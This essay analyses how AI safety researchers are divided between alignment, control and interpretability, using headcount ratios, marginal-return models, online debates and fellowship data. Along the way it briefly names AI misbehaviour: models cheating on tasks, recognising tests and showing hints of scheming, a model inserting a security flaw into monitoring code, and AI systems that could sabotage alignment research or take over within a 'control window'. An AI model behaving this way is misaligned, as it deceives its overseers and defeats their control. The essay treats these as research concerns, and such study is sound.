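|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 40 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 82, leaving out Anthropic | 262 | 40 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 122, the 2025 count | 302 | 40 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 140, invented | 320 | 40 | 8 to 1 |
| 151, scaled up to 750 people | 331 | 40 | 8.3 to 1 |
| 200, Nanda's rough estimate | 380 | 40 | 9.5 to 1 |

The relabelling moves the ratio nearly all the way to 8 to 1 with the 2025 count and slightly past it with the scaled figure, so the exact number of interpretability researchers matters little here. Anyone who uses the ratio as a target has to say which people it covers.

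The LessWrong post said the extra alignment researchers would come from areas that are neither alignment nor control, and gave interpretability as an example. Under that definition, reaching a ratio of 8 to 1 with 40 people in control takes 140 more people in alignment. If all 122 interpretability researchers in McAleese's table moved, alignment would still be 18 short. The arithmetic is the same whether a survey reclassifies these researchers as alignment researchers or they all stop working on interpretability, which would close the subfield.

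Counting all interpretability as alignment is also only one way to relabel it. Some of it, such as work on probes that watch a released model, could count as control instead. If a share s of the 122 researchers counts as alignment and the rest as control, the ratio becomes

(180 + 122s) / (40 + 122(1 − s)).

If all interpretability researchers count as alignment researchers, the ratio of alignment to control researchers is 7.6 to 1. If half count towards each field, it is 241 to 101, or about 2.4 to 1. Including interpretability raises the ratio only if more than about 82 per cent of its researchers count towards alignment, because that is alignment's existing share of the 220 people in the two fields. Counting even one in five interpretability researchers towards control would lower the ratio to 4.3 to 1, below what it is without them.

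One in five is a plausible share. In the review by Arb Research, lie detection and the monitoring of concepts make up about 16 per cent of the FTEs estimated for white-box work, and both agendas include monitors for models already in use. Adding pragmatic interpretability, which the review describes as a way to develop "monitoring and control tools", brings the share to about 23 per cent. These percentages are rough, because the agendas also include work that isn't control and the estimates overlap. Still, someone who sorted interpretability project by project, instead of moving it as a block, could easily conclude that control has more people than the original ratio suggested.

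Two other choices affect the ratio at least as much. The first is how many people to count as working on AI control. With McAleese's 11, the original 4.5 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. With 50, the top of Arb Research's range, it becomes 3.6 to 1. The control field is so small that counting or missing one team at a large company changes the ratio more than most arguments about definitions would.

The second is how far outside the established organisations to look. The LessWrong author also gave a wider estimate of about 1,500 people, which includes independent researchers, people on fellowships and university groups. It has 300 people in alignment and 100 in control, a ratio of 3 to 1 under the same definition of alignment. If interpretability also made up 20 per cent of this wider group, counting it as alignment would raise the ratio to about 6 to 1, still well short of 8 to 1.

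Including the product teams would have a much larger effect than any of this. If the 500 or more people in iterative alignment were added to the original 180, with no overlap, alignment would outnumber control by about 17 to 1. Researchers argue much more about whether interpretability counts as alignment than about whether these teams' work does, even though the second question involves several times as many people.

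### How a label could move people

Relabelling researchers can still affect what other people do next, if they make decisions using the count.

The definition most directly affects where researchers work when a funder has a target ratio. Suppose a funder can pay for 20 new researchers and wants four people in alignment for every one in control, which is within the range of 3 or 4 to 1 that one commenter on the LessWrong post preferred. If interpretability doesn't count as alignment, the funder starts with 180 people in alignment and 40 in control, and adding 12 to alignment and 8 to control meets the target with 192 and 48. If interpretability does count, the funder starts with 302 and 40, and alignment still has about five people for each one in control even if all 20 go to control. The funder would therefore put all 20 in control, 12 more than under the narrower definition.

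The LessWrong post proposes such a target, a ratio of 8 to 1. There is no sign yet that a funder or company has adopted it. The author wrote that being off by a factor of two wouldn't be egregious. Given how much the counts vary, that would be a sensible margin for anyone who did adopt the target.

Classification can also affect the headcount through grants set aside for a subfield. If a fund pays only for alignment, an interpretability researcher has to persuade it that the work qualifies, and a researcher who fails may change topic. Funders do use these labels. Arb Research's review lists "Interpretability grants" from Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, as a source of money for "model psychopathology", the study of strange behaviour in language models. The review puts that agenda in its black-box half. Here the label doesn't seem to have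 kept the money from people whom another survey would classify differently.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a similar case. Arb Research lists it among the year's output on control despite its name, so applicants would learn more from the project's list of topics than from its title. Neither example shows that anyone chose different work to qualify for a grant, and there doesn't seem to be a published case in which someone did.

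Training programmes could have a stronger effect, because many of their participants haven't yet chosen a subfield. A programme with separate tracks for alignment, control and interpretability has to decide how many places each gets. If it merged interpretability into the alignment track without adding places, applicants from the two fields would compete for the same ones. Keeping a separate interpretability track might leave the programme with more interpretability researchers than it would have chosen deliberately. Labels could plausibly affect intake in this way, but no documented example has come to light.

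Finally, a label affects what newcomers think they are joining. Arb Research says its review is partly meant to help new researchers orient themselves and learn some of their options. A newcomer who wants to find hidden goals in models, and who looks under the headings with "alignment" in them, will mostly find work on training and will miss the audit by Marks and colleagues, which is under *Pragmatic interpretability*. Someone else who hears about interpretability at an event like the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* might reasonably conclude that it is one of the main ways to do alignment research.

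The two newcomers might then respond differently to the same claim that alignment needs more people. The first would look for a job changing how models are trained, and the second might take one reverse-engineering circuits. Nobody appears to have surveyed new researchers about what work they thought "alignment" included when they chose a field, so the size of this effect is unknown. A training programme could measure it fairly easily by asking applicants to sort a dozen short project descriptions into alignment, control and neither, then comparing their answers with the projects they later chose.

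## Comparing one more researcher in each subfield

Deciding where the next researcher should work requires comparing what that person would add in each subfield, not just counting who works there now. Xu, who in 2024 urged alignment researchers to consider moving to control, thought it obvious that people should move until one more unit of research in either area reduces the chance of catastrophe by the same amount.

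### The rule and its simplest solution

If adding one person to control would reduce the risk more than adding one to alignment, then moving someone from alignment to control is an improvement. Each move eases the shortage of people in control and worsens it in alignment, so the next move helps less. Moves stop being worthwhile when one more person would reduce the risk equally in either field.

Let a be the number of people in alignment and c the number in control, and let V_A(a) and V_C(c) be the total reduction in risk that each subfield achieves. If the number of people is fixed and each newcomer to a subfield adds less than the one before, the best split is the one at which

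V_A′(a) = V_C′(c),

where V′ is the marginal value, the good done by one more person. The average value of the people already there doesn't matter. A subfield may have done a great deal of good and have little left for a newcomer to do.

To get numbers out of the rule, someone has to assume how quickly marginal value falls. A common simple assumption is logarithmic returns, V = w ln n, where n is the headcount and w is a weight for how much the subfield matters. Each doubling of the headcount then adds the same amount, whether it takes the subfield from 10 people to 20 or from 100 to 200. The marginal value is w/n, so the best split satisfies

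w_A/a = w_C/c, or a/c = w_A/w_C.

The best headcounts are proportional to the weights. With 240 people and equal weights, each subfield should have 120. If alignment has three times the weight of control, the best split is 180 in alignment and 60 in control. If the weights are equal but the actual split is 180 and 60, one more person in control adds three times as much as one more in alignment.

### When one subfield runs out of ideas sooner

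If returns are logarithmic, the best ratio of researchers between subfields stays the same as the field grows. This no longer holds if one subfield has fewer good ideas to work on.

Suppose one more researcher is equally valuable in alignment and control when each has 20 people. Suppose also that each doubling of headcount beyond 20 halves the marginal value in alignment but cuts it to a quarter in control. With a people in alignment and c in control, the marginal values are proportional to 1/a and 20/c², so they are equal when a = c²/20.

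| People in both subfields | Alignment | Control | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 2 to 1 |
| 240 | 180 | 60 | 3 to 1 |
| 600 | 500 | 100 | 5 to 1 |

As the field grows, control keeps gaining people but its share of the total falls. A ratio that suits a field of 240 people would therefore put too many in control at 600. Two people could also agree about the first 20 researchers in each subfield and still recommend very different splits, because they disagree about how many good control projects remain after that.

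### Xu's even split

Xu guessed that the best split between alignment and control among readers of his post was close to 50/50. Under logarithmic returns, that amounts to giving the two fields equal weight. He told alignment researchers that they had about a 45 per cent chance of doing more good, by their own values, in control.

He didn't explain why the figure was 45 and not 50, but it makes sense if a few readers already worked on control. Suppose 9 out of 100 readers did. To reach an even split, 41 of the other 91 would have to move to control, which is 45 per cent. This is the chance for a reader picked at random, and someone with unusual skills in either subfield should use a different number.

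He gave control so much weight because, he argued, whether people can safely use an AI system depends on both how aligned it is and how aligned it needs to be for the task. Researchers can make progress on either. He thought that few people were working on the second, and that it was much more tractable because it didn't require settling confusing questions such as what deception is. Those are reasons to expect one more researcher in control to add a lot, but they don't establish a particular ratio, and he called his guess naive.

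The replies mostly agreed that control should get more effort but disputed how much. Shah wanted more work on control but disagreed with the strength of the recommendation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that about 20 per cent of all safety work, and perhaps 30 per cent of safety work at AI companies, should go specifically to control that doesn't rely on a model's internals. An estimated 40 or so of 750 safety researchers work on control in 2026, which is around 5 per cent, whereas Greenblatt's 20 per cent would be 150 people.

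Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that more control work was good at all. He argued that better control makes AI more useful commercially and so speeds up the race to build it. If that harm outweighs the benefit, adding anyone to control does net harm, however few people already work on it. Logarithmic returns can't represent this view, because they make the first few people in any subfield extremely valuable. Someone replied to Dai that the most promising control research was unlikely to have much commercial value.

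### How 8 to 1 is reached

Alec Harris proposed the ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of alignment in the July 2026 LessWrong post. His main argument concerns a "control window", the range of capabilities over which AI systems could take over if it weren't for control research. The main benefit of control, on this account, is the useful alignment research that people get from AI systems inside the window. If x is an AI system's capability and r(x) is how quickly systems at that level do alignment research, the benefit is roughly

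∫ r(x) dx,

taken from the bottom of the window to the top. More control work is valuable if it makes the window wider, and more so if it adds capabilities at which AI systems do research quickly.

Harris uses an invented scale of AI capability to show why he expects small gains from adding control researchers. Without control research, AI systems could first take over at 200 points. The easiest control work might raise that to 225. Anyone who then joins the subfield has to restrain systems above 225, which are even better at getting around restraints. Alignment researchers face difficult data and training algorithms, but not a capable opponent, so Harris expects their methods to keep working as capabilities increase.

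He judged control to be around four times less impactful, a figure that doesn't come from the scale. It depends on his belief that ordinary training on human writing makes models fairly easy to align, and that undoing this would take a great deal of reinforcement learning. Harris argued in *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed* that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would push models towards seeking power. If that happens soon, alignment methods could also stop working early, and the fourfold difference would shrink.

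Harris then gave control a twofold boost because it is neglected, and arrived at 8 to 1 by multiplying four by two. But the boost favours control, so it ought to reduce alignment's advantage from four to two. One more alignment researcher today would then add twice as much as one more control researcher, which doesn't mean there should be twice as many alignment researchers. Under logarithmic returns, the ratio of alignment to control researchers has to double before this advantage disappears. Harris put the present headcounts at about 180 and 40, or 4.5 to 1, so the ratio would have to reach 9 to 1.

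The remaining gap is a matter of rounding. With headcounts of 180 and 40, logarithmic returns alone would give control a boost of 4.5 for neglectedness. But Harris also expected control to run out of ideas about twice as fast, which cuts the boost to 2.25. Let d be alignment's advantage when both subfields have the same number of people, r the present ratio, and s how much faster control runs out of ideas. The boost is r/s, alignment's advantage today is d ÷ (r/s), and the target is

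r × d ÷ (r/s) = d × s = 4 × 2 = 8.

Harris didn't set out these steps, but they fit all of his numbers. The present headcounts cancel out, so his wider estimate of 300 people in alignment and 100 in control gives a boost of 1.5 and the same target of 8 to 1. Miscounting people only affects how far the field seems to be from that target.

So the conclusion follows if returns are logarithmic and if running out of ideas twice as fast halves the value of a control researcher at every headcount. The second assumption is hard to defend, because a shortage of ideas should matter little in a small subfield and more as it grows. Suppose instead that doubling the number of people in control cuts the marginal value to a quarter, as in the table above, and that alignment has its fourfold advantage when each subfield has 40 people. The best split of 220 people is then about 178 in alignment and 42 in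 control, almost exactly the present one. If the fourfold advantage applies when each has 10 people, the best ratio is about 9 to 1. Harris asked readers to imagine equal numbers in both subfields but didn't say how many.

By his own standard, the field may not need to change much. He allows a factor of two either way, so any ratio between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 is acceptable. The present ratio is within that range among established organisations, but it is 3 to 1 on the wider count, which is below the range.

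### Lower ratios

Several commenters preferred a lower ratio. Harris's two guesses account for most of the distance between 8 to 1 and Xu's even split:

| Alignment's advantage at equal headcounts | Both run out of ideas equally fast | Control runs out twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Twofold | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Fourfold | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

One commenter agreed that alignment should have significantly more people than control but put the ratio at 3 or 4 to 1. Someone could reach that ratio by accepting Harris's fourfold advantage and rejecting his guess about ideas, which he based on "vibes".

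Another commenter wrote "2/3-1", presumably meaning 2 or 3 to 1, and thought control would help with imperfect models long before any of them could take over. If a model cheats on 10 per cent of hard-to-check tasks and safeguards bring that down to 2 per cent, people get much more useful work from it. A different commenter argued that Harris's window starts too late, because an AI system too weak to take over might still sabotage the research meant to align its successors. These are good objections to the fourfold figure, since Harris's main calculation leaves out everything below 200 points. If including that range doubled the value of control, alignment's advantage would halve to twofold and the target would fall to 4 to 1.

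The commenter who favoured 3 or 4 to 1 also pointed out that AI companies already want better-aligned models, for commercial as well as safety reasons. Counting researchers therefore overstates what someone adds by doing work that companies would do anyway. Harris replied that he hadn't allowed for this and that his target covered the whole field, including company researchers. If the companies were at 16 to 1 and did half of all the work, he would want researchers elsewhere to be at only about 5 to 1. So the advice to a newcomer could depend on whether they are choosing between two independent organisations or between two teams at a company.

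### Taking the extra people from interpretability

Harris said he might write another piece arguing that the extra alignment researchers should come from interpretability and similar agendas, but no such piece has been found.

His argument compares alignment with control, so at most it supports moving people from control to alignment. Moving about 16 people would produce a ratio of 8 to 1 among the 220 in those two subfields. To justify leaving control at 40 and bringing 140 people into alignment from elsewhere, he would need to compare alignment with the work those people do now.

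Assuming logarithmic returns gives a rough idea of how unfavourable that comparison has to be. When alignment grows from 180 people to 320, the value of adding one more researcher there falls to 180/320, or 56 per cent, of what it was. Each departure from the shrinking subfield also makes one more researcher there more valuable. Suppose interpretability has about 150 of the 750 people and all 140 who move come from there. The last move is then worthwhile only if one more interpretability researcher today adds no more than about 4 per cent as much as one more alignment researcher. Few people in this debate, including those who think interpretability is overstaffed, have claimed that the gap is so large.

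If the 140 came evenly from all 530 people outside alignment and control, interpretability would lose around 40 people instead of nearly everyone, and the threshold would be about 41 per cent, which is much easier to believe. Neither threshold includes the effects on the mentors and projects that the movers join or leave.

The quality of the work they move into also matters. Harris conceded that researchers disagree about why an AI system would become misaligned, and that much alignment work therefore misses the central problem. He thought researchers could stay on the critical path more easily in control research. If many of the 140 newcomers chose alignment projects that he thinks miss the central problem, the ratio would reach his target but risk would fall little.

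### If only the bottleneck matters

These calculations assume that a little more work in either subfield always helps a little. The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejected that assumption in a reply to Xu in *Mark Xu's Shortform*. He thought work that doesn't address a bottleneck is approximately useless, and he used the term "epsilon fallacy" for the hope that many small contributions will add up. He also noticed that Xu had called control tractable and neglected without claiming it was important. Wentworth would usually prefer a thousand people who each have a low chance of solving a major bottleneck to a thousand making steady progress on something else.

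If a good outcome requires both alignment and control to be good enough, the total value might be closer to the smaller of the two, min(V_A, V_C), than to their sum. This changes the shape of the returns, but the marginal rule still applies. While alignment lags behind, more control work adds little or nothing, so under the rule every new researcher would go to alignment.

Xu replied that people should work where effort makes the most difference, which needn't be where the problem is largest. He also doubted that anyone can identify a bottleneck in advance just by thinking, given the project's technical and philosophical uncertainty. Trying many things shows where the obstacles are, because each success makes one possible obstacle less worrying and each failure is evidence of a real one.

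Uncertainty of this kind leads back to a split. Suppose that exactly one of the two subfields contains the bottleneck, that work on the other is worthless, and that returns are logarithmic in the one that matters. If the chance that it is alignment is q, the expected value is

q ln a + (1 − q) ln c,

and the best ratio is q/(1 − q). Someone with no idea where the bottleneck is should want an even split. A ratio of 8 to 1 is right for someone who is 89 per cent sure that it is in alignment, and only certainty would justify putting everyone there.

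Wentworth accepted that not knowing where the bottlenecks are is a reasonable argument against concentrating on them, but he thought people already know enough in this case. Xu suspected that their real disagreement was about how to tell when one knows enough. The history of sparse autoencoders somewhat supports Xu's caution. Researchers built them to remove what looked like the main obstacle to interpreting a model, but simple probes then did better on some of the tasks that mattered.

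### Incremental progress and discoveries

In December 2025, Ngo criticised the pragmatic approach of Nanda's team as part of a broader objection to marginal reasoning. He thought such reasoning steers people away from important discoveries and had given a generation of safety researchers a "marginalist mindset".

In the exchange that followed, Ngo asked for more of what he called science-type work. It could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and people would know in advance that it would work. He contrasted it with engineering-type work, which tries to make models more aligned without that kind of understanding, and complained that much of the field had given up even on engineering and was trying to influence politicians. Shah credited most progress to modest steps, by which he meant engineering in Ngo's sense, which includes much of what most people would call science.

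Shah also had a more specific argument. He thinks the chance of success in a complex situation usually follows a logistic curve,

P = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where x stands for everything that makes success more likely. The slope of this curve is P(1 − P). It is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50 per cent, but only about 0.01 when the chance is 1 or 99 per cent. A modest improvement is therefore worth about 25 times as much in the middle of the curve as near either end. Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent, and Shah found it odd to combine that with so little faith in incremental work.

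Shah admitted that someone could hold both views. They might think there is a 70 per cent chance that things will almost certainly go well whatever researchers do, and a 30 per cent chance that things will almost certainly go badly. The overall chance of success would then be around 70 per cent, but small improvements would achieve very little in either case. He considered such views unusual.

Ngo replied that incremental work might reduce the danger, but he thought this would take luck and that the work could easily backfire. Within AI safety, only mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it is to be an agent with goals) seemed robustly good to him. Shah said that any sizeable group in AI safety has at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, but that the work as a whole still reduces risk substantially in expectation.

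Someone who shares Ngo's priorities would object to Harris's plan because it would take people out of one of the two subfields Ngo trusts most. The disagreement covers only part of interpretability, though. Ngo valued the ambitious attempt to understand how models work, but worried that the pragmatic version might end up producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

Shah's position is more useful to someone choosing between two projects, because Ngo's standard gives little help unless one of them is clearly more principled. Ngo has a stronger case that the field should reserve some people for research whose benefits nobody can estimate. Nanda's team also wants a fraction of the field to do curiosity-driven work, which it thinks may produce the largest breakthroughs, though members disagree about how large that fraction should be. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*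 explicitly makes a claim about the margin when it calls for more researchers to take a pragmatic approach. That claim could be right while most interpretability researchers follow their curiosity and wrong once most of them have become pragmatic.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ngo called cost-effectiveness "simply not very useful" as a concept in AI safety, partly because talent is scarcer than money and money can't buy it. The formulas above treat researchers as interchangeable, but exceptional researchers aren't.

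### Projects instead of labels

A new researcher joins a particular project rather than "alignment" or "interpretability" in general, and projects within one subfield can differ more than the subfields do. Suppose the financial adviser's company has room for one more person. On an invented scale, the internals team has three open projects that would gain 8, 2 and 2 from an extra person, and the training team has three that would gain 6, 5 and 4. The newcomer would add the most on the internals team, even though the training team has the higher average, 5 against 4. Advice based on averages would therefore send the newcomer to the wrong team. The next person should then join the training team, where the largest remaining gain is 6.

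Nanda's team describes differences like this within interpretability. It thinks a researcher can have a large impact much more easily by studying models that reason at length than by working on sparse autoencoders, because few people have explored such models. If so, someone could do far more good by changing projects within interpretability, which wouldn't change the number of researchers in each subfield.

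Labels are also misleading when a project helps with both alignment and control, as Shah told Xu most research does. Take weights of 4 for alignment and 1 for control, with 180 and 40 people. An alignment specialist then adds 4/180, or 0.022, and a control specialist adds 1/40, or 0.025. Now suppose someone who improves methods for detecting dishonesty does 70 per cent as much for each subfield as a specialist would. That person adds

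0.7 × (0.022 + 0.025) ≈ 0.033,

about a third more than the control specialist and half as much again as the alignment specialist. A survey might list this person under interpretability, outside both subfields, and a funder aiming for 8 to 1 might try to move them. The 70 per cent is invented, and for a project on circuits in a small model the right figure could be close to zero. That is why one weight for all of interpretability can't settle where its researchers should go.

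A researcher's skills can also reverse the answer. By Harris's unrounded figures, one more alignment researcher today adds about 1.8 times as much as one more control researcher. Someone who would be twice as productive in control as in alignment should therefore work in control, even if Harris's argument is entirely correct. For someone trained in interpretability, the relevant comparison is between the best project they could do now and the best one they could do after months of learning a new subfield.

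## Whether interpretability and control can take in researchers at no cost to other work

The choice between subfields only arises for people who would work on safety either way, and some interpretability researchers would otherwise have worked in another field. For example, a physicist might hear about the version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, teach herself to study models' internals, and give up a career in finance to do it. Her move would not take a researcher away from any alignment project.

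In July 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability's appeal was partly a good thing, because many people who otherwise wouldn't be doing safety work were now doing interpretability, "potentially me included". He added that it was also bad, because a bias towards one field leads people to allocate resources badly.

The best argument that interpretability and control can take in researchers without setting back other work is that both give quick results, which some people need to stay motivated. An interpretability researcher can change one part of a network in the morning and see the effect by lunch. Control researchers can build a safeguard, ask colleagues to attack it and count how often they get through. Much alignment research, by contrast, begins with a problem nobody can state precisely, and it may take years to learn whether an idea was any good. Someone who needs quick results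 might do excellent work in either subfield but give up on alignment within months. Moving that person to alignment would add almost nothing to it, and safety would lose a researcher.

A researcher who joins interpretability or control takes nothing away from other safety work only if they would otherwise have worked outside safety and their skills or motivation wouldn't have carried over to alignment. The resources they use, such as a mentor's time, computing power, a salaried post or a grant, must also be plentiful or of no use to other safety work.

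Recruiting a physicist into interpretability can take a researcher away from alignment research, even if she would have gone into finance had nobody recruited her. If she has the skills to work on training methods, and the same effort could have recruited her to do that, then the best alternative to interpretability was alignment research.

### Ten newcomers

Suppose ten people take up interpretability. Without it, six of them would have left safety and four would have done alignment research. Each also takes up two hours of a senior researcher's 40-hour week. For every year they work, interpretability gains ten researcher-years, alignment loses four, and senior researchers give up a total of half a year of their own work.

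The half-year slightly overstates the extra senior time spent on mentoring, because the four would have needed mentors in alignment too. If each had taken up the same 5 per cent of a mentor's year there, the extra time would be only 0.3 of a senior researcher's year.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what the work is worth. Let d be the share of newcomers who would otherwise have done alignment, m the share of a senior researcher's time that each newcomer takes, and s the number of newcomer-years that one senior year is worth. Let v be the value of a newcomer's year in interpretability, as a fraction of the value of a newcomer's year in alignment. Taking the newcomers in does more good than harm if

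v > d + (1 − d)ms.

With d = 0.4, m = 0.05 and s = 5, the right-hand side is 0.55. A year of a newcomer's interpretability work must therefore be worth at least 55 per cent of a year of a newcomer's alignment work. The table varies two assumptions and keeps s at 5.

| Newcomers who would have done alignment | Senior time each takes | Alignment years lost | Extra senior years | Lowest worthwhile v |
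|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 10 | 5% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 4 of 10 | 5% | 4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 8 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

Even in the top row, other work loses something, because somebody has to supervise ten people who would otherwise have needed no supervision. People who want interpretability to grow can accept some loss, since giving up four years of alignment research for ten years of interpretability could be a very good exchange. But they do need to argue that interpretability is valuable enough, and claiming that other work loses nothing lets them skip that argument.

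Mentored researchers can also replace the supervision time they used. If two of the ten later spend three months each supervising other people, they make up for the half-year their group used. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within two or three years should give this much less weight, since the later supervision may come too late.

### What the newcomers would have done otherwise

MATS is a fellowship that pairs people who want to do AI safety research with experienced mentors. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. This figure doesn't show how many would have done so without MATS, because people who apply to a safety fellowship are already interested in safety. It also combines all subfields, so it can't show whether interpretability fellows differ from the rest.

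Some MATS participants probably had alternatives outside safety. For autumn 2026, MATS said it was looking for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, and it welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Nanda, a longtime MATS mentor, has come across professors, software engineers and mid-career quantitative finance researchers, as well as undergraduates.

However, a person's alternative to interpretability changes over time. Before the physicist has heard of AI safety, her alternative is finance. Once she has moved to Berkeley for a fellowship and met people from a dozen research groups, it may well be control or alignment. So even if interpretability brought her into safety, it may be the wrong field for her to stay in.

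Nanda seems to accept this. He told 80,000 Hours that he sometimes advises people who aren't particularly specialised to take an opportunity outside interpretability. Cody Rushing, whom he supervised at MATS, now works full time on control at Redwood Research, which Nanda thinks is great. He also thinks that learning some interpretability can help people who are struggling to get into any subfield, because they pick up technical skills with few resources. If many people started in interpretability and then moved on, it would supply other subfields with researchers. But the skills are also useful in ordinary machine-learning jobs, and someone who leaves for one after a year has used a mentor's time for very little research.

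The features that attract outsiders to interpretability also attract people from other areas of safety. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin attributes interpretability's popularity to the romance of understanding alien minds, better teaching materials than newer safety subfields have, and how little computing power is needed to start. All three would appeal to someone who had already decided to work on alignment and was looking for a first project.

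A fellowship could estimate the mix by following applicants who narrowly missed a place. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of the programme's admissions, found that information from applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later evaluations, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them afterwards. Applicants just below the line are therefore probably much like those just above it, and their careers are a reasonable guide to what the successful applicants would have done without a place. If 25 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed an interpretability place were doing alignment a year later, ten interpretability places would take about 2.5 researchers away from alignment. The figure for alumni can't provide this comparison because it leaves out rejected applicants.

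### Mentors, places and money

*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which uses the same admissions data, puts each MATS cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If each fellow takes 5 per cent of a mentor's time, a cohort uses the equivalent of six full-time senior researchers while the programme runs, or about 1.4 years of one senior researcher's time over 12 weeks. That is a small amount for the field as a whole, but some mentors do much more of the work than others. Nanda had supervised around 50 people by mid-2025. He said mentoring and hiring limit how fast subfields can grow, however many people want to join.

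Places in Neel Nanda's MATS group are scarce even for people who get through the first round. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week online trial for roughly the top 32 candidates, only some of whom continue to the full programme. Places seem easier to get in MATS's later funded extension, which lasts 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Summer 2026* puts the extension's acceptance rate at roughly 80 per cent in recent cohorts, although fellows who doubted their chances may not have applied.

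When places are limited, a newcomer who would otherwise have left safety can still take a place from someone else. How much alignment loses depends on which resources the newcomer uses. Nanda thinks he would be much less effective in another subfield, so the time he spends supervising an interpretability fellow probably wouldn't otherwise have gone to good alignment supervision. Money is easier to move between subfields. MATS gives each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, so ten fellows cost $270,000 before housing, offices and staff. Unless the donor would pay only for interpretability, that money could support ten people in alignment.

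Computing costs beginners almost nothing, because they can do a first project in a free online notebook, but ambitious projects are expensive. The sparse autoencoders that Nanda's team released for Gemma 2 took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computation as training GPT-3. Computing for the ten newcomers might cost almost nothing in their first year and a great deal in their third.

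MATS calls reducing the risk from unaligned AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. It has an interest in saying so, since its business is training people. If MATS is right, the money spent on stipends matters much less than losing the mentors' time and the four people who would otherwise have worked on alignment.

Finding out whether interpretability is crowding out alignment would require the number of applicants, places and mentors for each subfield, which the track totals from MATS don't provide. MATS describes its largest track as including interpretability and control along with evaluations, robustness and scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Applicants can also choose several tracks, and they are counted in the total for each.

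### Whether the skills transfer

MATS puts all this research in one track, which treats many of the skills involved as common to several subfields. It tells applicants that the track is for them if their primary tool is machine-learning engineering. Mentors, however, look for more specific skills. In *MATS fellow selection*, interpretability groups gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skill, whereas control and oversight groups favoured software engineering and soft skills. This suggests that some good interpretability candidates would struggle to get a place elsewhere. The analysis gives less support to the claim that control takes in people at no cost to other work, because it found that control groups look for similar people to scalable oversight groups, and scalable oversight usually counts as alignment.

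These are preferences at admission, and mentors could be wrong about who would do well. Nanda believes people in AI safety worry too much about neglected subfields and assume that researchers are more interchangeable than they are. Short feedback loops motivate him and some of the best people he has supervised. He would be sad if someone slightly below the bar for control, but solid for interpretability, applied only to control and failed. But he thinks anyone indifferent between the two should probably choose the more neglected one.

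Wiblin doubted that 19- and 20-year-olds differ so much in what suits them. Nanda admitted that he had no trial data, but replied that fit matters most for exceptional researchers, because it's less clear that someone extremely good in one area would be as good in another. That answer weakens the claim that interpretability and control can take in everyone else without loss to other work. An outstanding specialist who chooses interpretability may be very little loss to alignment, but a competent generalist could probably have done either, and most newcomers aren't outstanding specialists.

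Suppose that recruiters could have persuaded three of the six people in the example who would have left safety to work on alignment instead, and that each would have been 70 per cent as productive as a typical newcomer there. The loss to alignment then rises from four alignment years to 4 + 3 × 0.7 = 6.1. The lower figure assumes that nobody tried to recruit them, so a funder deciding which subfield to advertise should use the higher one.

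Whole organisations have also changed subfields. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie suspected that Redwood Research had given up interpretability because it doubted the work's impact. Redwood later became a leading organisation in control. If many of the same people made that change, at least some interpretability skills are useful in control too.

### DeepMind's interpretability team changes direction

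Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a better-documented example. In December 2025 it announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability over the previous year.

Part of the reason was that models now showed hints of scheming, cheated on tasks and recognised tests, behaviour that researchers had previously had to imagine. Researchers had also become better at planting such behaviour in a model to study it. The team was also disappointed with its earlier work. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how closely they reconstructed a model's activations, and in his talk that December Nanda said he hadn't learned that much in the first half of the year. The team learned far more once it asked what the autoencoders could do on practical tasks. By the time it wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it thought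 the strongest argument for moving was that the new approach seemed to have more impact.

The team's reasoning depends partly on timing. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would be useful in the next two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives that soon. This reasoning gives less guidance to people who are confident that such AI is decades away, although the team thinks research with quick feedback makes faster progress whenever powerful AI arrives.

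The team asked what people with its members' training do better than others, and didn't conclude that they should become general alignment researchers. Its answers included working directly with activations, investigating in depth why a model did something, coming up with explanations nobody had thought to look for, and having experience in testing hypotheses about messy behaviour when the right answer isn't known. Nanda described the procedure as a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help advanced AI go well and keeps what seems critical, then narrows that to what suits interpretability researchers, and then to what they can test on today's models.

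In one of his examples, someone catches a model putting a serious security flaw into monitoring code. The model might be malicious or merely confused, and he doubted that people would respond properly without a rigorous account of what had happened. Producing that account requires thinking like an interpretability researcher, even if the answer is in the model's written reasoning.

The team found that its skills "transfer well to important and neglected problems" outside traditional mechanistic interpretability, which is decent evidence that they transfer to nearby problems. But its members chose problems that suited them, so their success is only weak evidence of how they would do in scalable oversight or in theoretical work on what it means for an AI to have goals. They also had access to Google's leading models, the models' training data and a lot of computing power. The team believes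 its approach works for people without those advantages, but leaves those people to judge their own situation.

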